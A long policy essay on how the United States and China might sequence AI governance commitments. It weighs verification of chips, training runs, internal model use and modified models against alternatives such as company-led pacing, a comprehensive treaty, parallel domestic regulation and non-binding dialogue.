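Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them, change them and run them on their own machines. An agreement between developers doesn't bind the people who downloaded the model, because they didn't sign it. The developer can't recall the copies or require anyone to register a new version. Cloud hosts can refuse to serve an unregistered model, but someone with a few chips in an office can run it without them.

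Such models also cross borders easily. Cursor, an American company, built Composer 2 on the weights of a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company, so an agreement among American developers alone would not have covered the base model. Moonshot authorised this use, but many people who download open weights have no continuing relationship with the developer.

Keeping the weights secret helps, but distillation can still pass on some of a model's abilities. New York lawmakers tried to address this in their original law, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the process used more than $5 million of compute. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, that buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause would have applied to models distilled with almost 30 times less compute than the main threshold. As Cooley notes, the amended law dropped the clause. In Europe, a company that distils a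 model counts the compute it spends generating private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model.

The decision to release is the last point at which an agreement can control an open model, and it is very easy to observe. Developers could promise to fine-tune each model for harmful purposes before release and withhold the weights if it became too dangerous. Outsiders, including rival governments, couldn't watch this test, but they could repeat it on the released weights. A rule on releasing weights is therefore far easier to check than a rule on what people do with them afterwards.

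### Should fine-tuning come last?

The best argument for leaving a fine-tuning commitment until last is that it could eventually prevent harm that other measures only punish. Outside testers can examine only the versions they receive, so they won't detect it if a company secretly removes the safeguards from an internal model. A lawsuit comes after the damage, and a government can't rely on its own courts to deter a rival state. If both sides could prove which versions their chips were running, they could stop a dangerous version before it did anything. Until then, a commitment would mainly restrict honest companies, so it makes sense to develop the proofs before signing one.

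The case for governing results instead of fine-tuning itself is that developers also fine-tune models to make them safer, and inspectors would struggle to tell that from harmful training. Tests measure what a model can do, whether it gained the ability through fine-tuning, distillation or a new tool. Security keeps thieves from stealing a model's weights and removing its safeguards, and SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Liability gives a company a reason to control changes that regulators will not see, and a court can order it to hand over its records.

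Each of these has limits. A catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth, and someone who alters a downloaded model may be impossible to identify. Companies also scored poorly on their White House commitment to secure model weights, though partly because they keep this work private.

For small changes, governing results is still the better approach. Governments can require tests, security and liability at home now, without waiting for a treaty or new chips, and without having to detect a three-day fine-tuning job. An agreement can count large reinforcement-learning runs under the same compute threshold as pretraining, so they don't belong at the end of the sequence either. The late step between rival states can then be a narrower promise that certain chips will run only registered model versions.

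This judgement would be wrong if a cheap change to a widely available model could cause a catastrophe, because tests and lawsuits would come too late. But a promise about fine-tuning wouldn't help either, since whoever made the change would probably not be a party to it. Governments would have to stop developers from releasing the weights of such models.

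## Scheduling the steps and judging when to move on

For rival states, the ratings suggest starting with commitments on chips and sites, then moving to large training runs, internal use, and finally a narrow promise that certain chips run only registered models. The ratings don't show how long each step should last or how the parties will know it has worked. A general promise to keep going isn't enough, since the parties to the 1963 test ban made one and the comprehensive ban took another 33 years.

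MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sketches a path in six stages. The United States and China start with a joint declaration, then move to confidential exchanges and advance notice of large training runs, and later agree on verified limits. MIRI calls this path hypothetical and sets no dates or tests for the stages. Harack and colleagues observe that the success of an arms-control deal or a civil-war settlement often depends on how the parties phase it in, because each side fears a sharp shift of power against it. They offer some techniques for gradual implementation but don't try to design the phases.

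### Dates, tests and events

The parties can move to the next step on a set date, once the previous step's checks have worked, or in response to an event such as a model reaching a dangerous capability. Each method gives a reluctant party a different way to stall.

With a fixed date, the agreement moves forward unless somebody stops it, but the date arrives whether or not the checks work. A reluctant party can do as little as possible until the last month and then say it isn't ready. It can also use the wait to move chips to places the next step won't cover.

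A test keeps the parties from relying on checks that don't work, but a party that dislikes the next step can make the test fail. It can delay inspectors' visas, hand over logs in an awkward format or dispute every result. The parties also need to define success, because a year without a detected breach could mean that nobody cheated or that nobody could detect it.

Planted errors would help test whether inspections are reliable enough to move on to the next step. Suppose a neutral team hides 20 errors in test copies of the declarations, such as a wrong chip count or a missing building, and inspectors must find at least 16 to pass. An inspection system that catches 90% of such errors would pass about 96% of the time, and one that catches 60% would pass about 5% of the time. The neutral team has to choose the errors, because a government reluctant to move on could plant ones that nobody would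 find.

IFP proposes a competition on a similar principle. Teams would run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else had cheated. IFP concedes that no contest could match what a top intelligence service would try, so if the checks passed, that would show only that they work against moderately skilled cheaters.

When an event triggers the next step, IFP suggests that governments and companies agree on the threshold in advance. One of its examples is an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption standard such as RSA or AES. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve may still accept an "if-then" rule like this, because those who think the threshold is far away give up little by agreeing. But a reluctant party can try to avoid the step by not running the test that would reveal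 the capability, keeping the result secret, or arguing about what "efficient" means. An event can also trigger a step before anyone has the tools to check compliance.

A combination of dates, tests and events would probably work best. Each step would start on a set date. A failed test could postpone it once, by six months, and an agreed event could bring it forward but never delay it. If the test still failed after six months, the party whose sites caused the failure would have to admit more inspectors or switch off some of its chips. IFP notes that a reliable international agreement today would probably need intrusive measures of this kind anyway. Making them the fallback would give a reluctant party a reason to finish the less intrusive tools. The fallback couldn't be too harsh, though, because a government that found both options intolerable would leave the agreement.

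### Making a step easier to accept

Governments may refuse even a well-timed step if it exposes too much at once. Harack and colleagues describe techniques for spreading the exposure over time, but each has a weakness that the schedule must allow for.

In cryptographic escrow, a government writes a declaration, such as a list of its AI sites, and gives the other side only a short code for each entry. It calculates each code from the entry and a secret random number, so nobody can work out the entry by guessing. When the government later reveals an entry and its random number, the other side recalculates the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The parties could start with a year's delay between handing over the codes and revealing the entries, then shorten it until they reveal entries immediately.

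The code proves that an entry is unchanged, but not that it was true. Harack and colleagues warn that a lie could go undetected until much later, and suggest opening some entries at random or in response to a challenge. Suppose a government seals 200 entries, 20 of them false, and inspectors open and check ten at random each quarter. They have about a 66% chance of finding a false entry in the first quarter and about a 99% chance within a year. Random opening can't find a site that the government left off the list. But if a satellite spots a suspicious building, the other side can ask for the entry at that location. If there is none, the omission is exposed, and the government doesn't have to reveal any other site.

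Exemptions let a government keep a few sites or jobs away from some kinds of scrutiny at first, and the number of exemptions shrinks over time. They could bring in a military that would otherwise block the agreement. Harack and colleagues point out that others can also learn from the number and size of the exemptions, for example how much of a country's compute goes to military AI. But an exempt site is the obvious place to cheat.

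Limiting the number of exempt chips protects better than limiting the number of exempt sites, because a single site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, while 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years. Even a 1,000-chip limit has to be lowered over time, because IFP estimates that training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, the same 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about 289 days if they started a year later. Governments will find the last exemptions the hardest to give up, whether they are hiding a forbidden project or protecting ordinary military secrets.

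Under delegation, a neutral third party does the checking first and the two states take over later. Inspectors' reports could reach the rival state after a delay that gradually shrinks to zero. If no suitable institution exists yet, the states could inspect each other until one is set up, then hand the job over to it.

The handover between neutral inspectors and rival governments' inspectors is a weak point, whichever goes first. A government that has got used to neutral inspectors may refuse to admit its rival's, and states that have been inspecting each other may not want to lose the information they gain. A third party may also lack expertise or come under pressure from one side. MIRI's draft treaty has no handover, because an international technical body and the two governments all do their own checking. This avoids the risk of a failed handover, but because the body must pass everything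 it learns to both governments, it can't protect each side's secrets as a neutral inspector could.

### A four-step example

The schedule below is an invented example for the United States and China. It is not a forecast, and neither government has proposed it. Month 0 is the month they sign.

| | Chips and sites (month 0) | Training runs (month 12) | Internal use (month 30) | Modified models (month 48) |
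|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | List sites above 10,000 H100s openly and those above 1,000 under seal. Report serious AI incidents within 72 hours. | Give two weeks' notice of runs above 10^26 FLOP and hold them at declared sites. Lower the threshold every year. | Log what unreleased models do in AI research. Keep each new model out of capabilities research for an agreed period. | Run only registered model versions on the declared chips. |
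| **Evidence** | Satellite pictures, sales records, chip counts and opened entries | Usage logs, power meters and reruns of sampled work | Access logs stored on separate machines, sampled jobs and interviews | Fingerprints of the weights and reruns of sampled traffic |
| **Condition for moving on** | Each side finds 16 of 20 planted errors. | Inspectors find 16 of 20 staged, unreported runs and wrongly flag few honest jobs. | Evaluators find 16 of 20 staged breaches without reading unrelated code. | A similar test allows the parties to extend the rule to smaller sites. |
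| **Response to a breach** | A correction within five days, then a visit | A pause of the cluster until its work matches its logs | Removal of the model from research, and wider access for evaluators | A return to the last registered version; for repeated breaches, switching off the chips |
| **Work that starts by month 0** | Train inspectors and keep new AI sites away from secret military ones. | Build the monitoring devices and let hostile teams attack them. | Define capabilities research and recruit evaluators whom both sides accept. | Open a register and develop tests for altered models. |

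The early duties are light so that both governments can accept them. The rule on training runs at first requires notice instead of imposing a cap, and inspectors could initially check a run only after it had finished. Harack and colleagues consider this a reasonable starting point, because governments often prefer a delay before others look at their work, and the parties could later extend the checks to earlier phases of training. Checking only afterwards means a government could complete a forbidden run before it was caught. This is tolerable while the only offence is failing to give notice, but would not be under a cap.

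The parties also need a way to resolve doubts quickly. Suppose in month 7 one side's satellite photographs a 30-megawatt building that isn't on the open list. Under the draft treaty's procedure, the other government has 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, that government must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal inspection request. Inspectors could be inside about six days after the question. The building could hold roughly 30,000 H100s, enough to complete about 6% of a 10^26 run in those six days. Once the threshold fell to 10^25, the same chips could complete more than 60% of a run in that time, so the deadlines have to get shorter as the threshold falls.

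MIRI's procedure has a serious flaw for this purpose, because either the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are those two countries. The draft also caps these inspections at 20 a year in each country. If the cap already protects the host from harassment, the two countries could allow each other a few of the 20 without a vote.

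The strongest responses to a breach that MIRI proposes include cyber sabotage and military strikes, which it reserves for the last resort. Threatening anything like that over a late incident notice would discourage governments from reporting incidents at all. The responses in the example therefore start small, and most of them take away what the party misused, such as a cluster or a model. None of them suspends the exchange of information, because that would leave both sides knowing less just when they have reason to worry.

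### The schedule against the clock

The example reaches its last step after four years. Ansari, writing in April 2026, cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely enough. If leading chip companies started in earnest today, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the two governments also signed now, the last step would begin 18 months to 4 years before the meters were in wide use.

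The development range in Ansari's paper comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which estimated that leading firms could make chips secure enough with 18 months to 4 years of technical work. Little of that work has been done since. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a 2026 forecast, finds that work on FlexHEG, a promising design for such hardware, has stalled after receiving about $4 million. It estimates that tamper-proof chips will take 6 to 12 years from early 2026 to reach wide use. Devices that are added to existing machines and show whether somebody has tampered with them could take 3 to 8 years. These figures are one forecaster's estimates of what is feasible with funding and cooperation, not predictions of the likely outcome.

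Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect rules on data-centre computation to become verifiable within a few years of serious effort, partly because their scheme of added devices and a shared testing facility doesn't need new AI chips. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum version of this approach, in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. One side declares its workloads, and the other checks them with devices fitted to the data centre and a separate cluster that can send very little data out.

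The example schedule must therefore rely on added devices and human inspectors, with secure chips as a later improvement. Even the added devices may not be ready in time, because Harack and colleagues' table of what states could verify assumes five years of serious effort, and those five years would end a year after the example's rule on modified models begins.

AI developers are moving much faster than this. IFP reports that the length of software tasks models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, models would handle tasks more than three times as long by the time the example's rule on training runs began, and about 116 times as long by month 48. If models could do a day's work at signature, they could do more than five months' work by then. This is a simple extrapolation. IFP mentions several things that could slow growth, such as a shortage of data,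 but growth could also speed up. According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, although Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

Training efficiency is the bigger problem for the schedule. At IFP's rate of tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train when the agreement is signed would take only 10^22 by month 48. A hundred H100s can do that in three days, and the chip lists in the example don't cover a site that small. Even if the notice threshold were lowered every year, it could still fail, because at some point the runs that matter become too short and too small for anyone to monitor. By then, verification would have to rely mostly on checks of which models run and what they do. The example schedule therefore leaves too little time for the tools to be ready, yet is still too slow to keep up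 with the technology. Governments can speed up only the preparation without the other side's consent.

AI might also speed up preparation by helping engineers design the devices. That would shorten development more than deployment, since somebody still has to manufacture the hardware and install it in thousands of racks. Chips already in use add to the delay because governments have to refit or replace them, and their number grows every year that companies install chips without security features.

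CNAS's partial answer is that governments can require the features now and decide later whether to use them. A staged rollout would begin with software updates, continue with tamper-evident chips, which need occasional inspections, and end with tamper-proof ones. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the proposed Chip Security Act would allow the US government to mandate anti-tamper features within two years. IFP is still urging Congress to pass it.

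### What has to start now

According to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by an optimistic count. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy, led jointly by companies and CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. The consortium would set goals, fund teams and track whether verification tools will be ready in time, which no organisation has a mandate to do.

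Shared hardware for testing should come first among IFP's proposals, because engineers can't attack a monitoring device without the machines it is supposed to monitor. A single rack can cost over $3 million, and IFP thinks an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips for a 100,000-H100 site would cost about $3 billion. A $50 million test cluster would add less than 2% to the cost of that site.

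A pilot data centre with all the checks installed is almost as urgent. IFP expects the pilot to take several rounds of building and revision, and an agreement on internal use or modified models will depend on devices that work together at an acceptable cost. IFP also wants the research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund earlier-stage ideas, and it wants prizes for well-defined problems such as identifying a workload from its power use. This research is worth doing in parallel, but the example schedule doesn't depend on any one project succeeding.

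Engineers also need to know which claims to verify. Amodo, which builds verification hardware, says it needs governments and companies to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind. For example, a device that shows whether chips are training a model may not be able to show which version they are running. IFP suggests that the United States and China use their new dialogue to discuss which technologies they would accept and whether they or a third party would operate them. That discussion would take very few resources and could prevent years of work on a device that one side would never allow into its data centres.

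The rule on modified models requires early work on both testing and hardware. MIRI expects minimal tools for secure model testing to arrive soon, but warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. It also finds that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them. Proof that a chip runs an approved version has little value if the tests behind the approval missed what the model can do.

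Governments can take a few measures even if every device is late. Intelligence agencies can start estimating how much compute rivals have and where it is. IFP recommends this partly because a crisis could force a deal before better tools exist. Harack and colleagues advise states not to build AI data centres next to advanced weapons or the plants that make them. Choosing a different site now costs little and avoids the possibly very high cost of moving a data centre later so that inspectors can enter it.

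IFP acknowledges that American government involvement could make foreign governments trust the tools less, but its plan puts speed ahead of international participation. That is reasonable for basic research but risky for the final devices, since China is unlikely to accept a sealed American device in its data centres. The plan also calls for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which gives Beijing another reason for suspicion. Cold War seismologists worked on shared methods for years before a treaty was in sight, and a joint team could similarly publish its designs and invite experts from both countries to try to break them.

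### Signs that the sequence is failing

A sequence can fail without an obvious breach if the parties keep attending meetings and filing reports while the activity that matters moves elsewhere. Inspectors can watch for several signs of this, though each can have an innocent cause.

Power use is the easiest to measure. A site that declares 20,000 H100s would be expected to draw roughly 20 megawatts. If it draws 35, it may have undeclared chips, newer chips that use more power each, or other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Ansari points out that no published study has measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms. The first step should be to ask for a breakdown of the load, and the second to count the chips.

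If a company files nearly the same paragraph every quarter while its models change a great deal, the people writing the reports may have stopped checking, or may be hiding something. But honest reports can also look alike, because they follow a fixed format and because lawyers like to reuse wording that a regulator has already accepted. Asking a specific question about one entry is a better test than judging the report's style, since somebody who did the work can usually answer within a day.

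A growing gap in ability between a company's internal models and its released ones could mean that the company is moving its most important work out of view. IFP wants companies to publish this gap, partly because a wide one could give a single company a great deal of power. The gap can also grow because a company delays a release to make the model safer, or because progress has sped up. For example, if a company always waits four months before release and the length of tasks its models can do doubles every seven months, its internal model will handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as its public one can. If the doubling time falls to three and a half months, the ratio rises to 2.2, although the company's release policy hasn't changed. Inspectors should therefore look at the release delay as well as the gap.

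Repeated postponement is the hardest sign to interpret, because a failed test is supposed to postpone the next step. New devices often arrive late for ordinary engineering reasons. Delay also doesn't always mean that a government has abandoned the step. Both parties to the 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests promised to respect it long before they ratified it. Postponement is more worrying if a government gives a different reason each time, cuts the budget for the missing tool or refuses extra inspectors as a fallback. A government that wants the next step but lacks the equipment has little reason to do any of these.

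One sign of cheating should lead to questions, and several should lead to an inspection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a party is cheating, and that each sign appears 60% of the time if the party is cheating and 20% of the time if it isn't. One sign raises the chance of cheating to 25%, two raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 75%. These figures hold only if the signs have separate causes. An overworked compliance office could produce both formulaic reports and missed deadlines, and inspectors who counted those as two signs would overestimate the chance of cheating.

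## When to use a different order

The example schedule takes 30 months to reach companies' internal use of AI models, even if no test fails. People who think the danger comes from internal use, or who doubt that the United States and China will sign anything, would start somewhere else.

### Start inside the companies

Amodei's plan, published on September 12, 2026, starts with embedded evaluators, then moves to coordination among companies in democracies, and ends with an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. In the second step, the companies would set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked AI progress.

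Amodei orders the steps by who has to agree, which for a rival state is almost the reverse of starting with what is visible. Anthropic could take the first step, admitting evaluators, without asking anyone. The second step, common standards, needs the consent of competitors, and Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support because they are legally difficult. The last step needs the consent of governments that Anthropic doesn't control. This order lets a willing company act at once, and its evaluators can later check the promises it makes in the second step. In a passage that The Indian Express quotes, Amodei argues that passing laws takes time and that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel.

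Other AI executives reacted warmly. Sam Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to the commentator Alberto. But Outlook India notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman's promise covers the one step a company can take alone, so it is weak evidence of whether competitors would accept limits on their speed.

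Donald Trump was much less enthusiastic. KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the day after the essay appeared, he said he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails". When a reporter asked whether he was minimising the risks, he replied "I'm not downplaying", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, saying China would overtake the United States.

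David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks is right about the first step, and about any company willing to slow down alone. But his advice doesn't solve the problem the second step addresses, which is that a careful company can lose customers to a competitor that keeps going.

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The US government had accepted the idea of internal controls, which outsiders can hardly see, but not a slowdown.

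China objected to its treatment in Amodei's essay. Amodei had written that global pacing would require Chinese cooperation. But he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (The Korea Times, 2026, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

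The plan's main weakness is that the early steps could make the last one harder. A government that had no part in writing the standards and can't buy the chips has reason to see the standards as an attempt to contain it.

Amodei's defenders can reply that the quarrel didn't stop the two governments from cooperating, since they apparently agreed on an incident channel within two weeks of the essay. In November, Amodei welcomed that channel and still wanted to maintain export controls. So modest cooperation can survive a dispute over chips, but a binding limit requires much more of both sides, and nothing since September shows that such a limit could survive one too.

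### Agree on everything together

MIRI argues for a comprehensive agreement because developers can improve AI models both by using more compute and by finding better algorithms, so a treaty that limits only one would let them keep making progress through the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore combines limits on training with restrictions on research, and provides ways to verify both.

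Governments could handle steady efficiency gains by lowering a compute threshold every year. MIRI worries more about sudden jumps. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that monitoring data centres wouldn't help.

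MIRI also argues for acting before anyone has trained a dangerous model. A cap on training does not restrict a model that already exists, and controlling how people run one would require more invasive measures. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another MIRI text, from If Anyone Builds It, explicitly advises governments against taking smaller steps first, because MIRI believes the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

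It might be possible to check a ban on research because, as MIRI points out, few people can do the work. MIRI counts 2,708 contributors named in the papers or announcements for six major models, and estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Inspectors could interview these researchers and keep track of where they work. This might reveal that a team had left to join a secret project, but it would intrude heavily on people who had done nothing wrong. It will also work less well as AI models do more of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people.

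A package is as hard to sign as its most difficult part, as the deadlock over nuclear test inspections showed. MIRI concedes that the political will for its proposed agreement doesn't exist. It also lists serious drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI capabilities, the end of the American lead and the risk that inspectors will leak secrets.

MIRI's best answer is that political will could appear suddenly, and leaders would then need a text ready to use. Although MIRI is among the strongest advocates of a complete agreement, it also sketches the staged path described earlier.

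The choice between a partial and a complete agreement depends heavily on how much danger the partial one would remove by itself. Suppose a complete agreement would remove 80% of the danger but has a 5% chance of success, while a partial one would remove 15% and has a 40% chance. The expected reductions are 4% for the complete agreement and 6% for the partial one, so negotiators who can pursue only one should choose the partial agreement. But if developers can easily shift their work, the partial agreement might remove only 5% of the danger. Its expected reduction would then be 2%, making the complete agreement the better choice. These invented numbers leave out any effect of the partial agreement on the chances of a complete one.

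### Act in parallel, or alone

Governments can also reduce risks without promising each other anything. Sheehan (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary. Each country tests and regulates its own AI because it considers this essential to its security, whatever the other does. The two governments also share some methods, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control.

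Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, even with an adversary. The United States could also learn from China, which already requires developers to register and test models. This approach puts domestic measures first and treats binding agreements as a bonus. It doesn't depend on trust, because officials who discuss a risk in detail can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about it. Sheehan would not relax chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because measures adopted half-heartedly as a concession are unlikely to produce good safety work.

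Self-interest is enough to make a government deal with risks that it expects to bear itself. It works less well when moving faster brings a national advantage but the possible harm falls on everyone. Sheehan admits that the approach may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. The approach still leaves room for a treaty, and officials who have compared safety tests for a year or two should find one easier to write.

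A bolder option is for the United States to slow down alone. Johnson makes the usual objection that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down considerably before losing the lead, because Chinese companies get much of their speed from following American ones. They can distil American models, buy training data more cheaply a few months later and copy methods that others have already tested.

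Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average, measured from public release. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often hold back their best models. IFP reasons that the leading American companies should be about 13 months ahead because they have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, but it estimates that distillation lets China make up about half of that lead.

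These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a slowdown would shorten the American lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute adds a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their compute, their lead before distillation would fall from 13 months to just under 10. If distillation still gained China 6.5 months, the American lead would be about three months. Giving up three-quarters of their compute would eliminate it.

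The 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay companies much less. If each new model makes research 20% faster, as assumed earlier, the wait sets a company back by 15 days per model. With four such models a year, the company would lose 60 days of progress a year, and a seven-month lead would last about three and a half years even if China didn't slow down. Johnson's objection is therefore much stronger against a moratorium than against a rule like this.

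ChinaTalk also considers longer delays before release. If American companies held each model back for another six months, their Chinese competitors would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might not shrink. But ChinaTalk acknowledges that this wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities. It would also lengthen the period in which only insiders can see what the most capable models do.

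The estimates rest on scarce evidence about distillation and could soon be out of date. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the United States will have more room to slow down. But The Korea Times reports that Chinese models already match American ones by some measures, and MIRI's draft agreement estimates that a complete American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. ChinaTalk is discussing a slowdown rather than a full pause, so the two don't directly conflict, but MIRI's estimate shows how soon a unilateral measure could stop being useful.

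### Talk, but sign nothing

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the American think tank R Street in the week before Trump's May visit to Beijing, supports talks but warns against any binding limit. It cites two treaties that left honest parties worse off. Japan withdrew from the naval treaty system in 1934 and built warships freely, after the other members had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly cheated. R Street expects an AI treaty to turn out at least as badly, because a research programme that complies looks the same as one that doesn't. It would settle for crisis channels, voluntary norms and discussion of shared concerns.

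R Street blames both failures on poor verification and how little a state lost by breaking the agreement, but poor verification doesn't explain Japan's withdrawal, which Japan announced openly. The naval treaties needed better terms for leaving. Under MIRI's draft, for example, a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. A government could refuse, but the others would see the refusal at once and could respond.

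The Soviet example is more relevant to AI. Between rivals, a promise about fine-tuning or internal use would bind whichever side was more honest, and it could be worse than no promise if the other side used the time to get ahead. The argument is much weaker for chips and large data centres, which satellites and sales records can partly check. Chip counts are a fairly good equivalent of naval tonnage for an agreement on hardware, despite R Street's claim that AI has no equivalent, but they don't measure how capable a model is.

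The case against signing therefore applies mostly to committing too early on practices that are hard to observe, and it fits well with an order that starts with observable ones. R Street would probably answer that even a verifiable limit helps China catch up, because the United States has more to give up. That is a fair objection to a tight cap on training, but a chip register or advance notice of large training runs would not reduce anyone's compute.

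### Put the greatest risk first

Visibility may not be the right thing to rank commitments by, since the worst harm may come from what companies do with unreleased models. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Many of them presumably see such research up close. The first criterion IFP lists for near-term policy is a focus on serious and irreversible harms.

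A rule on the most dangerous practice achieves little if nobody follows it. A better way to rank commitments is to multiply the share of the danger each one addresses by the chance that the parties comply.

Suppose limits on chips and training runs address 20% of the danger, and rules on internal use address 60%. Between two rivals, the chance of compliance might be 70% for the limits and 15% for the rules. The limits would then remove 14% of the danger and the rules 9%, so the limits, which are easier to observe, should come first. Inside one country with embedded evaluators, the chances might be 80% and 70%. The limits would then remove 16% of the danger and the rules 42%, so the rules on internal use should come first.

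Nobody knows how much of the danger each commitment addresses, and people who work on a risk may overestimate it. This hardly matters in the domestic example, because the rules on internal use still come first as long as they address more than 23% of the danger. The order is less secure between rivals, where the commitment on internal use would move ahead of the more visible ones if new monitoring devices raised the chance of compliance with it from 15% to 25%.

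Negotiators can still discuss the greatest risk early in the talks. IFP wants the United States and China to use their dialogue to develop guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities.

### Which order fits which conditions

| Condition | Order it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities may arrive within a year or two | Start inside the companies, or act alone | Neither has to wait for a foreign government |
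| Developers can easily shift work out of a limited category | Agree on compute, research and internal use together | A partial limit would mostly move the work elsewhere |
| A trusted regulator or evaluator can enter the companies | Put the greatest risk first | That observer can see the hidden practices |
| One side is far ahead | The leader slows down alone, or both act in parallel | The leader can afford it, and the other side may refuse to lock in its disadvantage |
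| Nobody can check the promise, and cheating pays | Talk, but don't sign that promise yet | It would bind only the honest side |
| Rivals are roughly level, distrust each other and have several years | Start with what is visible | They can check the early steps and develop tools for the later ones |

**In a treaty between rivals**, several of these conditions can apply at once and support different orders. The United States and China may have little time, developers can shift work into forms that are hard to see, and the United States seems to be seven to nine months ahead. There is also no inspector whom both governments would trust inside a laboratory.

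The lack of an inspector matters most, because without one each side would have to take the other's word that it was following a binding rule on internal use. The treaty should still follow the order of the example schedule, beginning with chips and sites. The shortage of time is a reason to sign the first steps quickly, and the risk of displacement is a reason to count later training along with pretraining. China's position behind the United States is another reason to start with notice instead of a cap, since a cap could look like an attempt to keep China behind.

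Two changes would justify another order. If a serious accident frightened both leaders, they might accept limits on compute, research and internal use together, and they should agree to them while both were still willing. If engineers built monitoring devices that both sides trusted, rules on internal use could come earlier.

In the meantime, each government can regulate its own companies without waiting for the other. This matters most for the practices the treaty would cover last.

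**Under a domestic law**, the government can demand records, send in inspectors and punish lies, and a company can't withdraw as a state can from a treaty, so how much a foreign satellite can see hardly matters. If the regulator is competent and independent, the law should start with rules on internal use, incident reports and evaluators, and use a compute threshold mainly to decide which companies it covers.

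Anthropic has proposed something close to this for the United States. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes beyond California's and New York's laws by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing a lenient one. The law would eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, because Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

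A company that helps write its own rules has an interest in mild ones, and a good law would give the evaluators' findings to a regulator that could act on them. But the timing is sensible, because disclosure starts first and evaluators follow within six months, soon enough to check the early reports while the records are still recent.

This order would work badly in some countries. If a regulator has few technical staff or depends on the companies it supervises, confidential access could give false reassurance, so the law should begin with disclosures that outside researchers can test. A country that imports all its frontier models has no laboratories to inspect, so its government would do better to require test results and access to each model as a condition of sale.
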